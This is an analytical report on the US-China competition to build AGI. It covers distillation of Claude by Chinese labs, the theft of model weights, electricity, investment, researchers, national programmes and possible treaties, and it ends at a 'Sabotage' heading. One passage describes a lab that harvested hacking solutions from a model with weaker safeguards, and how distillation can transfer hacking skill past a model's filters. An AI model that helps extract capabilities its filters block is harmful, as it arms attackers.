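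None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Moonshot didn't comment on Kratsios's claim in July. The Chinese embassy in Washington called that claim "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026).

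In the fullest official reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce says the accusations lack evidence and ignore how soon Chinese models come out after American ones. That short interval is weak evidence either way, since distillation would also shorten it. The ministry also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but names none. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's open models.

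### How much of Kimi K3 it explains

Researchers disagree about how much Claude contributed to Moonshot's K3. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Michael Froman (2026) that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. Models develop these traits when they are trained to imitate another model's text, but some of that text could come from public web pages.

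K3's weak hacking results fit the theory too. The Decoder explains that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few good examples. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, is a suggestive comparison. Anthropic says that before releasing it, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from another American laboratory's best model, because that model had weaker safeguards than Fable. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos at hacking.

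But the same Anthropic report weakens the argument. In the company's experiments, distilled models could gain hacking ability even when the collected exchanges contained little about hacking, because general reasoning carries over. If so, heavy distillation should have made K3 better at hacking than it was. Moonshot may also not have trained K3 much on hacking, which would explain the results without any distillation.

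Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, finds K3's other results "impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute objects that Fable had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out, too short a time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, agrees that Fable probably had no effect on K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that distillation, or training on another model's answers, mainly gives a model a start in a new subject, and that a lot of work remains. If imitation were enough, everyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, and nobody has. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

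Older Claude models are a more plausible source. Anthropic says Moonshot mostly used Opus, and Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers since at least February. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges total 230 billion to 575 billion tokens, more than ten times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Some of those exchanges came too late for K3 or never became training data, but the rest were probably enough to help. Most likely, Claude's answers gave K3 a useful start in coding and agent tasks, while most of its ability came from Moonshot's own training.

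### American models as research tools

Chinese laboratories also use American models to do research, which may matter more in the long run than copying the models' answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used it to launch and monitor training runs.

Chinese access to American models affects how much AI-run research widens the American lead. If a Chinese laboratory can use Claude, it gets help from the best model on sale instead of its own weaker one, and American companies have an advantage only from the models they keep in-house.

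Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off both this access and China's supply of American chips. The estimate combines the two measures, so it doesn't show how much distillation alone helps Chinese laboratories. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

### Theft of models and trade secrets

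Unlike distillation, stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities that its owner blocks for customers. A thief could also take a model that the owner has never released, which distillation doesn't allow.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While setting up a company in China, he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Such files could help a rival build better infrastructure, but they don't contain a trained model.

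Press reports sometimes confuse distillation with theft. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described Kratsios's April memo as a warning about foreign entities breaking into American networks. The memo, titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, describes the use of proxy accounts to extract a model's abilities.

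Laboratories probably couldn't keep out a determined state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, described five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND judged that laboratories would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

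### Catching up and overtaking

A laboratory that only copies stays behind the leader by however long copying takes. It can cut that lag from six months to two by copying faster, but it can't take the lead, because it can't copy a system the leader hasn't built yet.

Lambert objects that student models have sometimes beaten their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. This is a good reason not to say that a laboratory that distils can never lead. But Anthropic also had its own data and training methods, and a Chinese laboratory would need its own improvements to surpass Claude by distilling it.

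A thief could get ahead by developing a stolen model faster than its owner does. Suppose a Chinese laboratory steals the best American model just as American companies stop all development for six weeks. American companies normally gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If the Chinese laboratory gained half that, it would be 0.8 points ahead when the Americans restarted, and they would catch up six weeks later. The Chinese laboratory would therefore be first to AGI only if AGI lay within about 1.6 points of the stolen model. A longer pause, or a thief with more compute or fewer restraints, would raise that limit.

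Copying could also leave a laboratory more compute for new ideas. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to take the lead later. If distillation made China's compute three times as effective, a sevenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 2.3-fold. However, distillation saves compute only on abilities that another laboratory's model already has, so a laboratory that caught up would have to develop each new ability without that saving and with far fewer chips. DeepSeek's methods show that Chinese researchers can produce original ideas, so they could still reach AGI first, but the small lag isn't evidence that they would.

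American companies can also make copying harder. Anthropic strengthened its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5 and added further restrictions with Fable 5.1. These measures hadn't visibly slowed Moonshot by October, when its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days.

Keeping a model off the market is a better way to prevent distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. If American companies stop selling their best models as they approach AGI, Chinese laboratories will have only older ones to copy and could fall further behind.

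## Electricity, money and researchers

Besides chips, laboratories need electricity, money and researchers. China has far more electricity to spare, and American companies have far more money. Chinese universities train more of the leading researchers, though more of them work in the United States. As of late 2026, none of these limits either country as much as the chip shortage limits China.

### Electricity

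Official figures support the common claim that China added ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. CGTN (2026), citing China's energy regulator, reports that China had 3,890 gigawatts (GW) at the end of the year, up 16.1%, which implies an increase of about 540 GW. Seetao puts the increase slightly higher, at 550 GW. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, puts US additions at 53 GW.

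Both totals overstate how much electricity the new plants can supply. About 434 GW of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and solar and wind plants rarely run at full power. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47.3% of the country's capacity but only 22% of its output. In the United States, 27 GW of the 53 GW added was solar and 15 GW was batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

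The ratio is also likely to fall in 2026. China's power industry association expects the country to add 400 GW this year (Zhu, 2026, *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*). American developers plan to add 86 GW, but they probably won't finish all of it. They built 53 GW in 2025, after planning 64 GW (EIA, 2025, *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity*). If they complete the same share this year, they will add about 71 GW, and China will add between five and six times as much.

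To see what this means for AI, suppose a company installs one million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's specification, reproduced in *Energy Is All You Need*, gives about 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment outside the servers, then 40% for cooling, lighting and power losses. The whole site therefore needs

1,000,000 / 72 × 120 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 GW

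At full power, it would use about 23 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. China Daily reports that China used 10,370 TWh in 2025, more than double the American total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that consumption will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 540 GW | 53 GW |
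| One million chips as a share of that | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected growth in consumption in 2026 | about 570 TWh | about 100 TWh |
| One million chips as a share of that | 4% | about a quarter |

The growth figures are the better guide because they measure actual electricity use. American companies are installing several million such chips a year, so AI is straining the country's grid.

The strain on the grid mostly causes delays. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that power projects completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years after applying to connect to the grid, down from 5.5. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Transformers now take four or five years to arrive, and China is their largest producer.

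Experts disagree about how much electricity will limit American computing. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats it as the tightest limit. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the United States will probably build enough power capacity, because power is cheap compared with chips. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for the example chip costs about $2,300 a year. If the chip costs $30,000, a company that can afford it could also pay twice as much for power.

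Companies with money can also avoid the queue. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines. But the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* points out that turbines are scarce too, and that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Ostrovsky also says the grid would have 76 GW to spare if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%.

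Electricity supply already delays some American data centres, but the delays are small compared with the American lead in compute. American data centres had 52 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If half of the 12 GW never opened, the loss would equal about 12% of that capacity. The problem could be much worse by 2030. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted in *Electricity demand is surging* (Paraskova, 2026) warned that nearly all American grids may lack critical spare capacity by then, and that China could pull ahead in AI as a result.

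Electricity doesn't limit Chinese laboratories now and probably won't this decade. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, ruima cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that China's AI industry will need only 1–5% as much power through 2030 as the country added in the past five years. The American figure is 50–70%. But the Chinese figure is low partly because China's AI industry has few chips to run.

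### Money

In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times the Chinese total.

This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference in resources. It counts private financing rounds, such as venture capital, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their money. It leaves out the Chinese government's guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to promote. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If all of that had come in the last eight years of the period, it would average $23 billion a year. Adding this to the Chinese total would still leave the United States about eight times ahead.

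The larger omission is what big companies spend out of their own profits or borrowing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the same quarter, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan (City News Service, *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback*). The two Chinese companies together spent about $20 billion.

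ByteDance probably spends nearly as much as those two combined. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. If it is spending at that rate, the four American companies are spending five to six times as much as the three Chinese ones. Some of the money is not for AI, but this ratio is much closer than Stanford's to the sevenfold gap in compute.

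The spending gap has been growing. 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力，BAT二季度资本开支同比增105%，长期投入仍较美国同业克制* (2026) cites calculations by the investment bank Jefferies that Chinese cloud companies' capital spending rose 30% over the four quarters to June, compared with 76% for their American peers. But Chinese companies' spending grew faster in the last of those quarters.

For most of 2026, a shortage of chips rather than money held Chinese companies back. Deng (2026) reported in May that the shortage was limiting Alibaba and Tencent, and that both planned to spend much more as Chinese-made chips became available. By November, money had started to matter too. Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in during the third quarter, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might cut its capital spending and its target of 20 GW of data centres (HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*).

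American companies are under similar pressure. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America expects the big data centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. They will have to borrow the difference or sell shares, so the build-out depends on investors remaining willing to fund it.

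It isn't clear which country would suffer more if investors lost patience. Jefferies thinks American cloud companies are more exposed, because they need to sell AI services to recover their costs, while Alibaba and Tencent can also use AI to improve their advertising and shopping businesses. But the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026), describes China's AI industry as weakly profitable, since laboratories that give their models away rely on future income. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have already fallen to about a tenth of their peak. The four American companies could halve their spending and still spend nearly three times as much as the three Chinese ones, so a slump starting in 2027 would probably slow both countries but leave the United States ahead.

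### Researchers

The best-known count of leading AI researchers comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of those it classed as top-tier, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China, so China was keeping or attracting back many more of the people it trained. The count is now four years old, and people who publish at conferences only roughly represent those who build frontier models.

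The United States is also attracting fewer AI researchers from abroad. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017. The total number of researchers in the country may not have fallen, because most of those who came earlier are already counted as residents, and a drop in arrivals reduces the total slowly.

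DeepSeek is an example of a Chinese laboratory that may now depend little on researchers trained abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

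Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Earlier that year, the press reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees were required to hand in their passports. Chinese limits make it harder for American companies to recruit China's graduates, and American limits probably also help China to keep them.

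A lack of researchers doesn't currently seem to limit either side. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with about 300 employees, and American laboratories can pay enough to attract most of the people they want. If immigration stays this low, American laboratories could run short of senior researchers in the 2030s because fewer students will have arrived in the 2020s. By then, however, AI may be doing most of the research.

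### Patents and papers

China leads by a wide margin in AI patents and by a smaller one in publications. The Next Web puts China's share at 69.7% of the world's AI patents and 23.2% of AI publications. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, reporting on the same Stanford index, gives 74.2% and 17.8%. The figures may differ because they cover different years or were counted differently.

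Patent and publication counts are a poor guide to who will build the best models. A patent on a factory camera counts as much as one on a new way to train language models, and the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, counts as a single publication. American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, according to CIW, which suggests that they are more influential on average. Leading laboratories also keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so neither count includes them.

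Quartz reports from the same index that American developers released more notable models than Chinese developers in 2025, 50 to 30. Patents are a poor guide to frontier models, since they would have put China well ahead for years.

### Whether a later AGI favours China

Some analysts think China's chances improve the later AGI arrives. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the United States leads overall, but that the areas where China is gaining are "precisely those that are hardest to reverse". The reasoning is that the American lead depends on chips and money. China could eventually learn to make better chips, and investors can change their minds within months. Power grids and universities take decades to build, and China has been building both for a long time.

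A Chinese surplus of electricity will hardly matter if AGI arrives in 2028, because Chinese laboratories won't have enough chips to use it. The surplus could matter more if AGI arrives in 2036, when China might have good chips in large numbers while American companies are still waiting for power.

China's electricity supply could make up for its worse chips. Ostrovsky says American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. Europe 2031's figures imply that Chinese computing takes about 2.3 times as much power as the world average for the same work, so China would need roughly 230 GW to match those data centres. At constant load, that is about 2,000 TWh a year, or a fifth of the electricity China used in 2025. China's consumption grows by that much in less than four years, so the country could plausibly supply it.

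But China would also need tens of millions of chips, many times what Huawei now makes in a year. Extra electricity can compensate for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them. According to Crowdfund Insider, the ratings agency Moody's expects the gap in installed computing capacity to widen. The argument therefore depends mainly on Chinese chipmaking after 2030, which is much harder to predict than the size of the Chinese grid.

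If AGI comes later, the United States will also have time to fix its own problems. A transformer ordered today with a five-year wait would arrive at the end of 2031, too late for an AGI in 2028 but well before one in 2036. Waits for grid connections have already begun to shorten, and Congress could make it easier for researchers to immigrate at any time. China could slow some of this progress by restricting exports of electrical equipment, but American companies would then have a strong reason to build factories to make it themselves.

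The American lead might also grow in the meantime, if better models bring in more revenue and speed up research. Still, a longer wait probably helps China somewhat, because the United States is ahead now and has more to lose from change.

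## Whether the American and Chinese governments are trying to build AGI

Neither government has announced a programme to build AGI. Both want to lead the world in AI and are spending public money on it, but their published plans are mostly about industry, science and defence. Companies are the ones aiming to build AGI. Either government could still affect which country builds it first by pooling its companies' chips, restricting its companies or interfering with the other country's efforts.

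Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if the main aim of its AI policy is to get there before anyone else. A country that only wants a strong AI industry doesn't meet this definition. A racing country would avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow its rivals.

### What Chinese plans commit the government to

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main AI strategy in 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. China could meet both targets without AGI, through factory robots, medical software and self-driving cars.

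China's AI Plus policy of August 2025 focuses on getting people to use AI. It calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting these targets doesn't require human-level AI.

China's current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, mentions embodied AI, meaning AI that learns by acting in the physical world through robots or vehicles. According to American Affairs, Chinese supporters of embodied AI tend to see it, rather than ever larger language models, as the way to AGI. The mention could therefore reflect official interest in AGI, but China's large robot industry explains it equally well. In American Affairs' view, the most influential position in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

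The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which adds to the confusion. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Communist Party leaders, called for attention to it in April 2023, and the city of Beijing soon issued measures to promote it. But High Capacity, a newsletter by the China researcher Kyle Chan, finds that the city's measures hardly differ from ordinary AI policy. They support computing, data, models and applications, and contain nothing about a radical change in society. How often the term appears in official documents is therefore a poor measure of interest in AGI.

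Xi Jinping's remarks have a similar emphasis. At a Politburo session in April 2025, he called for combining AI with industry and for better computing infrastructure, according to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. When he met President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). A leader might say this whether or not he expected AGI soon.

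Chinese companies are much more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Moonshot and Z.ai also describe AGI as their aim. China could therefore be first even if its government never makes AGI a goal, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have advanced without a government programme.

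### What American plans commit the government to

American documents mention a race much more often, but they also leave AGI to companies. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It mainly proposes cutting regulation, building data centres faster and exporting American AI, and it doesn't fund a government AGI project.

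The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a national programme. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It tells the Department of Energy to combine the government's scientific data and supercomputers on one platform, train scientific models on it and use AI agents to run research. The aim is to speed up science in fields such as energy and materials. Parts of such a platform could help to build AGI, but a model that predicts how a new alloy behaves is far from one that can do most intellectual work.

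Only one official American document explicitly calls for an AGI programme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI and data centre companies long-term contracts, and the industry priority access to scarce supplies, rather than build the system itself. Its recommendations aren't binding, and no such programme had appeared by December 2026.

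The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is about safety. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean any kind of AI.

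American policy doesn't fully meet the definition of racing either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the US has loosened its chip export controls several times, which a government set on beating China would hardly have done. The administration has since tightened them again, so its policy is at best inconsistent.

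Analysts in each country seem to find an AGI plan more easily in the other country's documents than in their own. For example, a Chinese scholar writing in China-US Focus interprets American orders going back to Trump's first term as a strategy for leadership in AGI, and says that China's own strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept.

### The dispute over whether China is racing

In the most thorough recent study, Jacob Stokes of CNAS examines four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it isn't the main goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

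The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that American actors have constructed and promoted almost the entire story that China is racing to superintelligence. He bases this partly on the views of Chinese policy advisers. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw today's methods as promising but probably inadequate. They wrote that Beijing wanted AI to help move its economy to a new stage.

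Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, agrees, and told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming to achieve AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* extends the point to most Chinese developers, who compete on efficiency, adoption and robots. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions, and they matter because both companies are on any short list of Chinese laboratories that could build AGI.

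The other half of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is about who spread the story of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes a small group of people who moved between research institutes and the Biden White House and shaped the 2022 export controls. Companies had their own reasons to promote the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records that OpenAI warned the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that OpenAI used the race with China to argue against copyright rules that would have cost it money.

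This is good evidence that Americans had motives to exaggerate, but they could still be right. The history of the story therefore isn't enough to establish what China is doing.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. It describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. This description seems accurate, but the same system would also suit a government that only wanted better factories. Jamestown also treats Wu's speech about AGI as a sign of what the Party believes. Chief executives in China do pay attention to what the Party wants, but Wu also needed to impress investors.

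Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) make a stronger version of the argument because they look at state-funded science. They say China is pursuing AGI alongside applications, through large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, among other routes. A number of leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes leading state institutes that are testing this approach in Wuhan.

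If one of those routes worked, people tracking benchmark scores and chip counts would have had little warning. However, there is no public sign that any of those routes is close to matching the best language models on general tasks, and governments fund many lines of research that they don't expect to succeed soon.

Beijing's chip policy may be better evidence of its aims than its publications. The government restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, when Chinese laboratories were short of chips. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have let them buy every chip they could get. Beijing doesn't seem to be in a hurry, though it may be planning for a longer race in which a domestic chip industry matters more than a year or two of faster research.

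Everyone in this dispute relies mainly on public documents, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in them. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warned some years ago that the United States and its allies couldn't monitor Chinese work in enough detail. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country shows the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, which suggests that neither has a secret programme, but this evidence covers only secrecy that outsiders can notice.

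A big secret programme would be hard to hide completely. A training run on the scale of OpenAI's Astra might tie up, for three months, about an eighth of the AI compute China had at the start of 2026, and Chinese companies would notice that much going missing. But a state laboratory with a few thousand chips and a new idea, or a classified American one, could easily escape attention.

### What a national programme would change

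Pooling chips would at first help China more than the United States, because Chinese companies have so few each. China will have perhaps 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the government gave half of them to one project, it would have 1.7 million, as many as OpenAI used a year earlier. If the American government did the same with the United States' roughly 31 million, its project would have more than 15 million. China would therefore gain ground by pooling only while American companies kept competing separately.

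The real gain would be smaller because China's chips are a mix of Nvidia and Huawei models spread across many cities, and large training runs work best on identical chips with fast connections between them. The government would also have to take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers.

A single programme also gives up the benefit of having several teams try different things. Suppose AGI needs a new method, and each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of finding it in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

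1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A merged programme would have to raise its own chance of success from 20% to 67% to match the chance that at least one of the separate laboratories succeeds. The example is a little unfair to merging, because laboratories duplicate each other's work, so their chances aren't independent. A merged programme could also run several teams, but managers who control all the chips tend to favour the approach they believe in.

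Secrecy would have advantages and drawbacks for both countries. If the American programme stopped selling its best models, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy, but taxpayers would have to replace the revenue that now pays for chips. Many of the programme's Chinese-born researchers might not get security clearances. A secret Chinese programme would stop publishing open-weight models and lose the outside developers who test and improve them, but American companies would also lose access to Chinese methods.

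Reorganising an industry also takes time. When the lead is a few months, a merger that disrupts research for half a year could let the other country build AGI first, even if the merger would have helped after two years. The commission's plan avoids most of these problems because companies would keep competing. Something like it is more likely in the United States than a government takeover. A merger would be less of a change in China, where the state already builds computing centres and directs companies more closely.

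Whether either government tries to build AGI probably depends on what its leaders come to believe about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds superintelligence could easily disarm everyone else and stop all rival AI programmes. The "extinction doctrine" holds that people would lose control of superintelligence. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over a lot of human work without overturning the balance of power.

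China's AI Plus policy fits the third view, and so does most of what the American government does, despite its talk of winning. A leader who accepted the dominance doctrine would have a strong reason to start a national programme at once. If one country clearly built AGI, that could persuade the other's leaders to accept the doctrine, but too late for their country to be first.

### Regulation or a ban at home

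The United States would lose its lead most quickly if it stopped its own companies while China's carried on. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason reported in November that Casar also wants the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Even this narrower ban would stop American companies from using AI to build better AI, which might otherwise widen the American lead.

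Neither ban looks likely soon. Trump has said the United States won't be "putting on brakes", and he can veto bills for the two years he has left in office. But his party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and a serious accident could change minds. A ban after 2028 is much more plausible.

The race with China is one of the main arguments against regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium never became law. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that clear rules can speed up innovation, though much of the research he draws on is about environmental rules, and its findings may not apply to AI. Even so, the rules American companies face now, such as audits and incident reports, might delay each model by only weeks, which would matter only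 if the two countries were almost level.

China could slow its own companies too. Its government can stop a company without passing a law, and Xi's remarks about human control suggest he might do so if a model frightened him. That would make the United States more likely to build AGI first.

### An agreement between the two countries

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and talked about AI each time. At the May summit in Beijing, they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In Washington in September, they created a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

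On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a version in which AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which does not rule out autonomous action in smaller ones.

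None of these agreements limits how anyone trains a model, so they don't affect who will build AGI first. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen and forecast more tension over chips. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

Trump explained in September why he wouldn't go further. In remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival. If he believes this, he has little reason to accept a limit. The main test-based estimates put the lead at no more than about eight months.

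Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show why supporters of racing expect cooperation to fail. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

They think these payoffs leave out the danger of racing. Suppose the risk of disaster from racing alone lowers a country's payoff by 1.5 points. The lone racer then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both countries held back. Each country would prefer to hold back, as long as it trusted the other to do the same. On this view, an agreement becomes more likely as leaders take the risk of losing control more seriously. Xi's and Bessent's statements about human control are a small step in that direction.

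The main difficulty with a pause would be trust. If both countries stopped for a year and kept their promises, they would restart as far apart as before. But if China secretly kept working, it could catch up in about four months, so inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that it isn't clear whether governments would accept the monitoring a treaty needs. Better methods may also let developers build powerful systems on ordinary hardware, which would weaken any treaty over time.

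Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. This plan would almost guarantee that the United States built AGI first, but it assumes that China would not react as its position got worse. A binding limit on training before 2029 seems unlikely, though less so than before the three summits.

### Sabotage

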